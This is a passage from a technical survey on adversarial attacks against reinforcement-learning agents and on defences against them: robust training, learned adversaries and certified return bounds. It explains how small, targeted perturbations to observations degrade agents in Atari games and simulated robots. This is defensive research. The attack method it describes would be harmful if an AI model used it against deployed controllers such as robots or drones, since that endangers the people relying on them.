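TaxiNet misread unaltered images. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) found that an attacker who can alter the images needs only tiny changes to greatly reduce an agent's score. The researchers used three reinforcement learning algorithms to train neural networks to play four Atari video games from screen images, then altered the images before they reached the trained networks. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more.

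Their attack calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the network's preference for its usual action. It then moves every pixel by the permitted amount in the more harmful direction:

$$\hat x=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x)\big),$$

where $J$ is a loss that rises as the network turns away from that action. The input consists of four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Each change is minute, but all of them push the same way, so their effects add up. In another version, the attacker could change a few pixels by a lot, and in Pong the result was a fake ball below the real one.

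Changes computed on a different network trained for the same game also worked, though less well, so the attacker does not need a copy of the agent's network. But the attacker must be able to alter the image at a point in the system where brightness is stored more finely than in an ordinary image file. Such files store brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so saving the altered image in one would erase a change of 0.001.

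### A true state and a false observation

In 2020, Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave such attacks a mathematical form, the state-adversarial MDP. It adds to an ordinary MDP a set $B(s)$ of observations that the attacker may show the agent when the true state is $s$. Usually this set contains every observation in which no measurement differs from its true value by more than a perturbation radius $\varepsilon$:

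$$B(s)=\{\hat s:\ |\hat s_i-s_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every measurement } i\}.$$

The agent chooses its action from the falsified observation $\hat s$, but the next state depends on the true state $s$. The transition probabilities are correct here, whereas in the storm problem nature changed them and the agent saw the true state. The attacker is also stronger than the drifting sensor in Kraske and colleagues' analysis, because it can choose any reading within the radius every time, while drift shifts the probability of each reading by a limited amount.

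For a fixed policy $\pi$ without memory, the value under the worst attack satisfies

$$\tilde V^\pi(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\tilde V^\pi(s')\Big].$$

Repeated backups solve this equation because the attacker faces an ordinary MDP. Its actions are the false observations, its reward is the negative of the agent's, and the agent's fixed policy is part of its environment. There is therefore always a strongest attack that needs neither memory nor randomness. If the problem is too large for exact backups, an attacker can train a second neural network by reinforcement learning, which requires only watching how the agent responds.

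### Three states without a best memoryless policy

Choosing the agent's policy is harder. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states in a ring and two actions, "stay" and "move to the next state". Moving earns a reward of 1 in state 1, staying earns 1 in states 2 and 3, and the other choices earn nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that sees the true state can collect a total discounted reward of 100 from any starting state by moving in state 1 and staying in the others.

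If the attacker can show any state, it can show state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when the agent is in state 2 or 3, so this policy always acts wrongly and collects 0. A policy that tosses a coin collects 50 from every state, because its actions do not depend on the observed state. A policy that moves with probability 0.1 does better still, with values of about 61, 66 and 63 for the three states.

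No memoryless policy is best from every state. To collect 100 from states 2 and 3, the agent must stay no matter what it observes, but then it earns nothing from state 1. A designer who knows how often each starting state occurs can still maximise the average. If all three are equally likely, always staying is best, with an average of 67.

Randomisation protects the agent only by making its actions depend less on falsified observations. Memory can protect it better, because an agent that knows it starts in state 1 can move once, stay forever and collect 100 without looking at any observation. If the agent does not know where it starts, memory alone cannot help in this example, since the attacker can show it the same state at every step.

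In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), Zhang, Chen and several of the same colleagues tested whether memory protects an agent on a grid with traps. An attacker that reported a neighbouring cell instead of the true one repeatedly led the agent into a trap when it followed the policy that is optimal without an attack. With the attack held fixed, the agent's problem becomes a POMDP in which the attacker supplies the observation model. An eight-node finite-state controller computed for this POMDP obtained an almost perfect reward. This result covers only one attack, and an attacker that adapted to the controller might do better.

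### From similar actions to a bound on lost value

An attack can do harm only if the policy acts differently on nearby observations. Let $D$ be the largest total-variation distance between $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$ and $\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)$, over all states and all permitted $\hat s$. Let $V^\pi$ be the value without an attack, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ the value of taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards, and $\hat s$ the attacker's choice in state $s$. Subtracting the two Bellman equations gives

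$$V^\pi(s)-\tilde V^\pi(s)=\sum_a\big[\pi(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid\hat s)\big]Q^\pi(s,a)+\gamma\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\big[V^\pi(s')-\tilde V^\pi(s')\big].$$

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the first sum, the attack moves at most $D$ of the probability to worse actions, and each unit moved costs at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. The second sum is at most $\gamma$ times the largest loss $\Delta$ in any state. Therefore

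$$\Delta\le\frac{D}{1-\gamma}+\gamma\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\Delta\le\frac{D}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

If rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, the bound is $2R_{\max}$ times as large. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrected the constant published in 2020, which was slightly too small (by 1% at a discount factor of 0.99).

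The bound is as weak a guarantee as the simulation lemma. At a discount factor of 0.99 and a $D$ of 0.01, it allows the agent to lose its whole return. The bound is useful in training because it identifies a quantity that a learning algorithm can reduce without simulating attacks.

For a robot, the policy usually draws its motor commands from a bell curve with centre $\mu(s)$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that does not depend on the state. Total variation is awkward to compute, so Zhang and colleagues used the KL divergence, which bounds it through $D_{TV}\le\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. Training then minimises the usual loss plus

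$$\kappa\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\tfrac12\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big),$$

where the sum runs over the states visited and $\kappa$ sets the weight of this smoothness penalty. If a motor command has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the worst false observation shifts its centre by 0.1, the state contributes 0.02 to the sum. For an Atari agent that always takes the action with the highest value, the penalty instead applies when a permitted change would bring another action close to the top or past it.

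An ordinary gradient search for the worst $\hat s$ never moves if it starts at $\hat s=s$, because the difference and its gradient are both zero there. One solution is to add random noise to the search. The other, convex relaxation, calculates an upper limit on how much the network's output can change within the radius, and training reduces that limit.

### Ten environments in 2020

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty on four Atari games and six simulated robots, using three learning algorithms. The Atari attacks could change each pixel by 1/255. The table gives average scores without an attack and under the strongest attack tried, with the penalty computed by convex relaxation. Higher scores are better.

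| Environment | Ordinary agent: no attack / attack | With smoothness penalty: no attack / attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,168 / 733 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 4,620 / 914 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 6,401 / 4,690 |
| Ant (four legs) | 1,487 / 142 | 2,254 / 1,820 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 / 92 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Reacher (arm) | −4.4 / −27.9 | −5.2 / −12.4 |
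| Pong | 21 / −21 | 21 / 21 |
| Freeway | 34 / 0 | 30 / 30 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 / 56 | 1,235 / 1,232 |
| RoadRunner | 45,534 / 0 | 44,638 / 44,678 |

In Pong, the attack reduced a perfect score to the worst possible one, and the penalty completely removed this effect. On Hopper and Walker2d, the attack still reduced the score by more than half. The penalty also improved the unattacked scores of Humanoid and Ant, perhaps because a smoother policy is easier to learn when there are many measurements.

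Training on attacked observations, the usual remedy for image classifiers, failed. A Hopper agent attacked during half of its training steps scored 174 even when tested without an attack. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the underlying difficulty, which is that the effects of an attack compound along a run. A strong attack can therefore make the task unsolvable and leave the agent nothing to learn from, while a weak one produces no robustness.

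### Training against a learned attacker

The 2021 study replaced these fixed attacks with one that learns. In ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), the agent trains against a fixed attacker, then the attacker trains against the fixed agent, and the cycle repeats. The attacker starts weak and improves with the agent. Because an agent under attack faces a POMDP, Zhang and colleagues also tried policies with a recurrent network as memory.

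The learned attacker was stronger than the attacks of 2020. The best earlier attack made an ordinary Ant agent almost stop, with a score of 268, while the learned attacker made it run backwards and score −872. The next table gives scores without an attack and under the strongest of six kinds of attack. For each method, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness.

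| Robot | Ordinary | Smoothness penalty | ATLA, no memory | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 2,559 / 976 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

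Without memory, ATLA did worse under attack than the penalty on all four robots. Adding memory improved ATLA on all four, but memory without ATLA did not protect the agent (Ant scored −513 and HalfCheetah −886). The combination in the last column was the most robust on every robot. Zhang and colleagues explain this by two separate weaknesses. A network may react erratically to tiny changes in its input, which the penalty corrects, and a policy may be poorly suited to unreliable observations, which ATLA and memory address.

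### Worst-case values, beliefs and a harder test

ATLA has to train a second agent and collect data for it. A method from 2022, WocaR, avoids the extra data by learning a second value function for the worst case. After each step with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, it moves the worst-case value of the chosen action towards

$$r+\gamma\min_{a\in A(s')}\underline Q(s',a),$$

where $A(s')$ contains the actions that some permitted false observation could provoke. Convex relaxation gives this set. The agent then favours actions whose worst-case value is high, so it learns to avoid situations where one wrong action would be ruinous.

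WocaR and the smoothness penalty both use only the current observation, whereas a belief-based method acts on a belief about the true state. Updating that belief requires an observation model, which is not available when the attacker is unknown, so these methods must assume or learn how the attacker behaves. Adversarial Counterfactual Error, published by Roman Belaire and coauthors in 2025, trains an agent on such beliefs. It needs two additional networks, and it did not converge within two million training steps when Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou tried it in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026).

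The same study tested older methods much more severely. A learned attacker's strength depends on its training settings, and Andam and colleagues found that the settings that work best against one agent often fail against another. An agent tested with only a few settings may therefore seem robust because the attacker was poorly tuned. They trained 2,328 attackers for every agent, while earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. The table combines results from their two 2026 articles and gives scores without an attack and under the most harmful attacker.

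| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| ATLA, no memory | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR with smoothness penalty | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |

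Several agents that performed very well without an attack performed very badly under one. But the retest separated components that the original methods had combined. WocaR originally included a smoothness penalty, and the best ATLA agents of 2021 combined that penalty with memory, which the retest did not try.

Andam and colleagues offer a reason the smoothness penalty helps WocaR so much. They proved that an attack can reduce the return by at most the sum of two terms. WocaR reduces one term, and the penalty reduces the other.

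The last two rows are their own methods. Advis uses runs recorded without an attack to estimate the return under attack. It gives more weight to runs whose actions an attack would make more likely, so it needs no extra data or network. RaC-Radial adjusts the weight of its robustness terms during training. The designer sets a tolerable loss, such as 20% of the return, and the weight rises while the estimated loss exceeds this limit and falls otherwise.

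Training aims for this limit but doesn't guarantee it, because the practical algorithm drops part of the bound and estimates the rest from samples. The Hopper agent trained with a 20% tolerance lost 43% of its score under the most harmful attack. A stricter tolerance can also make an agent less robust. Under one type of attack, the HalfCheetah agent scored 888 when trained with a 10% tolerance and 4,680 with a 20% tolerance.

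### Removing weights from the network

Another approach makes the network less sensitive by pruning it, which means setting some of its weights to zero. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) starts from the bound on lost value and limits $D$ to at most the perturbation radius times a product of the sizes of the network's weight matrices. Setting a weight to zero never increases a matrix's size by the measures the paper uses, so pruning a finished network never loosens the bound.

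The title claims more than the theorem proves, because a tighter bound does not always mean a more robust policy. Suppose a network copies a measurement $x$ into two internal units and outputs their difference. The output is always zero, so no attack can change it. If pruning removes the second unit's weight, the bound tightens, but the output becomes $x$, which an attacker can change. Pruning can also worsen the policy's ordinary performance, and Pedley and colleagues include this loss as a separate term in their analysis.

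Their experiments pruned networks gradually during training. The theorem does not strictly apply in that case, because the remaining weights can grow. On Hopper, scores under attack rose until about 40% of the weights were gone. HalfCheetah kept its ordinary performance up to about 70% pruning, but Walker2d's robustness collapsed beyond 50%. At the best pruning level for each robot, the score under attack was 1.1 to 1.6 times the score without pruning. None of the four attacks tested used an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, the kind that proved strongest in 2021. The gains may be smaller against such an attacker.

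### The cost of preparing for the worst

Critics of worst-case training can point out that it can reduce ordinary performance and that it prepares the agent for errors that real sensors rarely make.

On HalfCheetah, the smoothness penalty reduced the unattacked score from 7,117 to 3,632. Random noise within the same radius harmed ordinary agents far less than attacks did. It lowered the score of the 2020 study's Walker2d agent by only 3%, while the strongest attack lowered it by 80%. Across the robots in the 2020 and 2021 studies, the loss from random noise ranged from nothing to about a third of the score.

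How much the lost performance matters depends on how often attacks occur. With the 2021 HalfCheetah scores, the penalty raises the average score only if an attacker interferes in more than about 49% of runs. For ATLA with memory and the penalty, the threshold is about 15% on HalfCheetah and about 7% on Ant. On Hopper, both methods beat the ordinary agent even without an attack. The loss in performance therefore depends on the method and the robot, and better methods have reduced it. The average score is the wrong measure if a single fall destroys the robot.

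Random errors are easier to produce during training than worst-case ones, but they can leave a weakness unnoticed. *Admissable* (2026) trained simulated robots to cope with missing measurements, an ordinary sensor fault. Some agents trained with measurements missing at random, and others with the most harmful ones missing more often. The second group did better in the worst case on all three robots. The advantage was largest on Ant, the robot with the most measurements, where the randomly trained agent still failed catastrophically when one particular measurement was missing. Random draws seldom hit the worst case, as in the power-management problem.

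A harder objection to answer is that the perturbation radius describes the wrong errors. It allows errors in every measurement at once, in the most harmful combination, which is rare, but excludes a single large error, such as a sensor reading zero after a cable breaks. Protection against errors inside the radius may not extend to those outside it, and can make other errors more harmful. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) found that adversarially trained Atari agents were more sensitive than ordinary ones to low-frequency changes, which vary slowly across the image, as shadows and changes in lighting do. Such changes are much more common than an attacker who adjusts single pixels.

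Designers can also leave the policy unchanged and check its actions during operation. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) proposes a filter that does this for small drones that must keep their distance from one another when satellite positioning becomes unreliable. The filter can supplement or replace robust training.

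## Neural-network policies with a guaranteed minimum return

Andam and colleagues' retests showed that an agent's score under attack is only as reliable as the attacks used to measure it. A certified minimum return does not depend on which attacks anyone has tried, but it is hard to obtain for a neural network because the proof has to cover many steps of interaction between the network and its environment.

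### From a certified action to a certified return

Convex relaxation can prove that no permitted change to a given observation alters the agent's action. If this proof succeeds at every step of a run, attacks cannot change the return. But *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) points out that the guarantee is lost if the proof fails at even one step, because a changed action may lead the agent to states that the unattacked run never reached and the remaining proofs do not cover. Requiring every action to stay the same is also stricter than necessary. In Pong, for example, the paddle's movements matter little while the ball is flying away from it.

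A useful bound on the return therefore has to let some actions change and limit the consequences. These depend on how the environment treats small deviations. Suppose a falsified observation can push the state off course by at most $e$ at each step, and an existing deviation grows by a factor $g$ per step. After $T$ steps the deviation can reach

$$e\,\frac{g^T-1}{g-1}.$$

With $e=0.01$, this is 11.6 after 50 steps if $g=1.1$, but never exceeds 0.1 if $g=0.9$. The same sensor error can be harmless or ruinous depending on whether the system corrects itself, so analysing the network alone cannot certify a return.

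### CARRL: the action with the best lower bound

Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, stayed with single actions. Their method, CARRL, works on top of a finished network that estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action. Given an observation $\hat s$, the true state can be anywhere in $B(\hat s)$, the set of states within the perturbation radius. CARRL computes a lower bound $Q_l$ on each action's value over this whole set and takes the action with the highest bound:

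$$a=\arg\max_a Q_l(\hat s,a),\qquad Q_l(\hat s,a)\le\min_{s\in B(\hat s)}Q(s,a).$$

Suppose a robot sees a pedestrian 1 metre ahead, and the measurement may be wrong by half a metre. Let its network assign these values at a true distance $x$:

$$Q(x,\text{straight})=1-2\max(0,1-x),\qquad Q(x,\text{swerve})=0.6+0.2\max(0,x-1).$$

At the observed distance, going straight is worth 1 and swerving 0.6, so an ordinary agent goes straight. But if the pedestrian is actually half a metre away, going straight is worth 0 and swerving is still worth 0.6, so a robust agent swerves.

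Finding the exact minimum is too slow for large networks, so CARRL bounds each function $\max(0,z)$ in the network above and below with straight lines. For $z$ between −0.5 and 0.5, the lower line is $0.5z$, which falls to −0.25 although $\max(0,z)$ is never negative. The lower bound for swerving drops to 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.55, but the bound for going straight stays at 0, so the decision is the same.

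The certificate limits how much worse the chosen action can be than the best action for the unknown true state. It equals the highest upper bound of any action minus the lower bound of the chosen action. With exact bounds, this is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. With the straight-line bounds, the upper bound for going straight rises to 1.5, and the certificate weakens to 0.95.

Everett and colleagues assume that the trained network's values equal the true optimal ones. If they may be off by $\alpha$, the certificate has to grow by $2\alpha$, and $\alpha$ is unknown for a real network. Even with perfect values, the certificate applies to a single decision, not to the return. The optimal values are those of an agent that sees the true state from the next step onward, the same optimistic assumption as in the QMDP method. If the certificate is at most $g$ in every state, the losses over a whole run add up to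 at most $g/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $g=0.4$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is 40 in a task whose highest return is 1.

In a pedestrian simulation, a robot moving at 1 metre per second received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and −0.25 for a collision. Collisions became rarer as CARRL allowed for larger errors in the pedestrian's position. The reward improved up to an assumed error of about 0.1 and dropped sharply above about 0.2. At 2.0, the robot ran away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal. Everett and colleagues suspect that very cautious actions partly undermine their own purpose by taking the robot into situations its network was not trained on.

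On the cart-pole task, an attack with a radius of 0.075 cut the ordinary agent's score from 200 to 105, and CARRL with an assumed radius of 0.1 restored the full 200. Computing the bounds raised the time per decision only from 0.24 to 0.68 milliseconds. In Pong, the attacker shifted the ball downward by up to 7 pixels. CARRL could check every possible ball position, and it did best when its assumed shift was close to the real one. However, the attacks targeted the ordinary agent's decision rule, so an attacker who knows that the agent uses CARRL might do more damage.

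For a sensor with bell-curve errors, no finite radius covers every possible error. Everett and colleagues suggest a radius of two standard deviations, which covers about 95% of errors. This is reasonable for one decision, but the chance that 100 independent readings all stay within the radius is below 1%.

### Randomized smoothing: a bound from noisy runs

Kumar and colleagues certified the return itself. Their agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every measurement before its network sees it, both in training and in operation. The attacker has one budget $B$ for the whole run,

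$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t\|\epsilon_t\|^2}\le B,$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is the change to the observation at step $t$. The attacker may save the budget for critical moments and react to everything that has happened so far.

The noise makes a slightly falsified observation hard to distinguish from a true one. Let $p$ be the probability that the noisy agent achieves some result without an attack, such as winning a game. Then under every attack within the budget, the probability is at least

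$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable lies below $x$. If the agent wins 95% of games and the budget equals $\sigma$, it still wins at least 74%. With twice the budget, the guarantee falls to 36%.

This formula comes from image classification, where an attack shifts a single bell curve. In a game, the attacker's later changes can depend on the earlier noise, so the observations no longer follow a shifted bell curve, and Kumar and colleagues needed a new proof. They first show that an attacker gains nothing by randomising. They then show that no attack on any game can do more damage than one particular attack on the least favourable game. This attack uses the whole budget on one measurement at the first step, and the game's outcome depends only on whether that noisy measurement lies below a threshold. The bound is therefore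 the best possible given only $p$, $B$ and $\sigma$.

The designer certifies an average return by applying the formula to every score threshold. Suppose a cart-pole agent scores at least 150 in 95% of runs and the maximum of 200 in 80%. With a budget of half of $\sigma$, the guaranteed percentages are 87% and 63%, so the average is at least 150 × 0.87 + 50 × 0.63, or about 163. The designer estimates the original percentages from a sample of runs, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen confidence. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 runs and 95% confidence.

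The method needs no model of the environment and no analysis of the network. The guarantee applies to the environment where the runs took place, so runs in a simulator certify the return in that simulator. If a real robot's motors are weaker than the simulated ones, $p$ is wrong and the bound may fail even without an attack.

The experiments covered cart-pole balancing, a car that has to climb a hill, Freeway, and a one-point version of Pong. In cart-pole and one-point Pong, the smoothed agent's guaranteed average score was higher than the score an undefended agent achieved under attack. For a full game of Pong, the certificates became too weak to be useful.

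The definition of the budget is part of the reason. Huang and colleagues' attacks change every pixel slightly in every frame. A change of 1/255 in each of 7,056 pixels over 100 frames uses a budget of

$$\frac{\sqrt{7{,}056\times100}}{255}\approx3.3$$

on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. To guarantee even a 50% chance of winning for an agent that normally wins 95% of games, the noise would need a standard deviation of 2 per pixel, which is twice the difference between black and white. Smoothing suits attacks that are small in total, while the perturbation radius limits each measurement separately and lets the total grow with the length of the run.

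Later work extended the approach. *CROP* (2021) also bounds percentiles of the return. By the formula above, an attack with a budget of $\sigma$ cannot push the median return below the 16th percentile of the unattacked return. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the average return by optimising over a set of probability distributions, and *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains policies to have a larger certified radius.

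### CAROL: following sets of states through a learned model

*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) introduces CAROL, which certifies returns in the state-adversarial MDP, where the attacker can use the full perturbation radius at every step. The proof requires equations for the environment, so the agent learns a second neural network that predicts the next state and reward. Like TaxiNet's confusion matrices, this network is a simpler model that replaces something too complicated to analyse directly.

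CAROL uses abstract interpretation, a technique from program verification that runs a calculation on a whole set of values at once. It represents a set of states as a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each measurement. At each step, it widens the box by the perturbation radius to include every possible observation, passes the widened box through the policy to get a box of actions, and passes the states and actions through the model to get the next box of states. The lowest reward in each box counts towards the certified return.

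In the paper's two-step example, the state starts at 1. The next state is the sum of the current state, the action and zero-mean random noise, and the reward is the state plus the action. The policy chooses an action equal to the observed state, and the attacker may shift each observation by up to 0.5.

| | Without attack | All permitted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| First observation and action | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
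| First reward | 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Second state, before noise | 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Second observation and action, before noise | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Second reward, before noise | 4 | 2.5 to 5.5 |
| Average return | 6 | 4 to 8 |

The certified return is 4. An attacker can force this value by always reporting a state that is 0.5 too low, so the bound is exact here.

CAROL handles the random noise by drawing samples, calculating the worst case for each and averaging the results. This is slightly pessimistic, because it allows for an attacker who knows the noise in advance.

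During training, CAROL compares the policy's ordinary reward in the model with its worst-case reward. If the difference exceeds a limit set by the designer, CAROL increases a penalty on it until it is within the limit. Yang and colleagues used a one-step horizon for this penalty and longer horizons for the final certificate. Each training step takes about twice as long as in MBPO, the underlying algorithm.

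### The learned model and the real environment

A guarantee proved on a learned model may not hold in the real environment if the model is wrong. To account for this, CAROL widens every predicted box by $\varepsilon_E$, a limit that the model's prediction error stays within with probability at least $1-\delta_E$. In the two-step example, an error of 0.1 in each predicted state and reward would lower the certified return from 4 to 3.6. The widened bound covers falsified observations and wrong dynamics together, a combination that Kraske and colleagues' search for tolerable sensor drift does not cover.

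The second allowance is for predictions that break the limit. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true worst-case return satisfies

$$R\ \ge\ \hat R-\frac{1}{\sqrt\delta}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}}{N}}-\big(1-(1-\delta_E)^T\big)\,C .$$

Here $\hat R$ is the bound computed from $N$ sampled runs of $T$ steps, and $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the bounds from single runs. The middle term accounts for sampling error. In the last term, $C$ bounds how much the return can drop when a prediction is off by more than $\varepsilon_E$.

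These corrections are large in the experiments. With 25 sampled runs and 95% confidence, the middle term equals 0.89 standard deviations. Yang and colleagues chose $\varepsilon_E$ so that 90% of predictions stay within it, which makes the factor in front of $C$ 0.65 for 10 steps and 0.88 for 20. The constant $C$ can grow exponentially with the horizon, because an early error alters all later states.

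The preprint's $C$ is probably too small. The proof multiplies a deviation by $L_E L_\pi$ at each step. Here $L_\pi$ measures how strongly the action depends on the state, and $L_E$ measures how strongly the predicted next state depends on the current state and action. This factor leaves out the direct effect of the current state on the next. A robot that ignores its observations has $L_\pi=0$, but an error in its position still carries over to the next step. Including the direct effect gives a factor of $L_E(1+L_\pi)$.

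The bounds that Yang and colleagues report include the widening but not the two subtracted terms, so they hold for any environment that stays within $\varepsilon_E$ of the learned model at every step. If the real environment has a 90% chance of staying within that limit at each step, independently of the other steps, it does so for 10 steps in a row only 35% of the time. The error estimate is also uncertain, because it comes from states that random policies visited, and a well-trained policy may visit others. The "real" environment in these tests was the physics simulator MuJoCo, so a physical robot would need a further allowance for error.

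### Certified bounds and returns under attack

Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on four simulated robots. They trained the policies with perturbation radii of 0.05 or 0.075 but certified them for a radius of only 1/255, or about 0.004. CAROL's policies had better certified bounds than policies trained with MBPO, Zhang and colleagues' smoothness penalty or RADIAL-PPO, which trains on a bound for the one-step loss. But a full run lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the bounds were already poor at a horizon of 10 steps for Ant and 20 steps for HalfCheetah.

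The next table gives average returns over full runs, without an attack and under an attack designed to change the policy's action as much as possible. The attack uses the full training radius.

| Robot | MBPO | Smoothness penalty | RADIAL-PPO | CAROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,246 / 2,874 | 3,424 / 3,214 | 3,547 / 3,100 | 3,290 / 3,201 |
| Ant | 4,052 / 406 | 5,369 / 5,327 | 4,694 / 4,479 | 5,697 / 5,362 |
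| HalfCheetah | 7,706 / 2,315 | 3,194 / 3,232 | 3,687 / 3,410 | 5,822 / 3,962 |
| Walker2d | 3,816 / 3,617 | 4,272 / 4,444 | 2,935 / 3,023 | 3,784 / 3,774 |

CAROL had the highest returns under attack on Ant and HalfCheetah, although its lead on Ant is within the variation between runs. None of these returns is certified, because the radius is 13 to 19 times the certified one and the runs are far longer than those the certificate covers. The attack was also fixed, and fixed attacks tend to be weaker than learned ones.

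A policy's true worst-case return lies between its certified bound and its return under the strongest attack anyone has found. When Yang and colleagues plotted both from the same starting state, the certified bound always stayed below the return under attack, but the gap widened with the horizon. They suggest that the attack may have been too weak and that errors from the box calculation and the model may have accumulated.

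Boxes can produce such a gap even in a stable system. Suppose an agent moves halfway towards zero at each step, based on a reading of its position that may be wrong by 0.1. Its position never deviates by more than 0.1 from where it would be with a perfect sensor, because each move also halves the previous deviation. A box stores the limits of the position and of the action separately, which discards the fact that the agent moves further left when it starts further right. The calculated deviation then grows by half at each step instead of shrinking by half, and reaches 5.7 after 10 steps and 332 after 20. CAROL's final evaluation uses CROWN, a tighter method than boxes, but approximation errors still build up.

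Smoothed agents also did much better under attack than their certificates guarantee. The certificate has to hold even for a game that depends on a single threshold, whereas in Pong an agent can recover from a bad first observation. But Kumar and colleagues could not rule out that their attack was weak, since it is hard to plan an attack against random noise.

### Certificates for cautious objectives

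An average return can hide rare disasters. In September 2026, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extended smoothing certificates to an objective that penalises variation in the return $G$:

$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta G}\big]\approx\mathbb E[G]+\frac\beta2\mathrm{Var}[G],\qquad\beta<0.$$

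A more negative $\beta$ means more aversion to risk. For example, a policy that earns 10 in 80% of runs and nothing in the rest averages 8, but at $\beta=-0.2$ its value is 5.9, less than that of a policy that always earns 7.

Li and colleagues bound the attacker's effect by taking the worst case across all probability distributions over runs that are close enough to the unattacked one. They compute this worst case from sampled runs by optimising over two numbers. For one of the two kinds of budget they test, they measure closeness by total variation, and up to $2\Phi(B/2\sigma)-1$ of the probability can move. If the budget $B$ equals $\sigma$, that is 38%, so a 95% chance of winning would fall to 57% under this looser rule, compared with 74% under Kumar and colleagues' formula.

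Their derivation assumes that the attacker falsifies only the first observation. Their reason is that an early error affects everything that follows, but this does not prove that later attacks are no worse. Kumar and colleagues' theorem supplies the missing proof for both budgets in the experiments, because it puts the same limit on the effect of any attack spread over the run.

Li and colleagues trained policies with different values of $\beta$ and compared their certified bounds. On Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the bound rose as $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. The bound also rose and then fell on cart-pole and on a machine maintenance problem. The same pattern appeared when they certified the plain average, so a designer who does not care about risk may still get a better guarantee from moderately cautious training.

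The maintenance problem suggests why. A machine wears out through ten levels, and repairing it costs 2 before it reaches the last level and 5 after. The best policy repairs the machine once its wear reaches a threshold, and risk-averse training lowers this threshold. If the sensor reads level 6 when the machine is at level 8, a policy with a threshold of 7 fails to repair it, while one with a threshold of 5 still does. If the threshold is too low, the cost of needless repairs reduces the bound.

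Risk-averse training had its greatest advantage at large budgets, where the certificates depend on little besides a policy's worst runs. On Lunar Lander, $\sigma$ was 0.05 and the budgets went up to 1, but a budget of 0.3 already allows nature to move 99.7% of the probability. Risk-averse training improves the worst runs, so it would raise the bound at large budgets even if the policy's reactions to false observations stayed the same.

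Li and colleagues describe their work as the first to improve such certificates instead of only calculating them. CAROL and *CAMP in the Odyssey* had already trained policies to have better certificates, but without adjusting risk aversion.

### Certifying safety separately from reward

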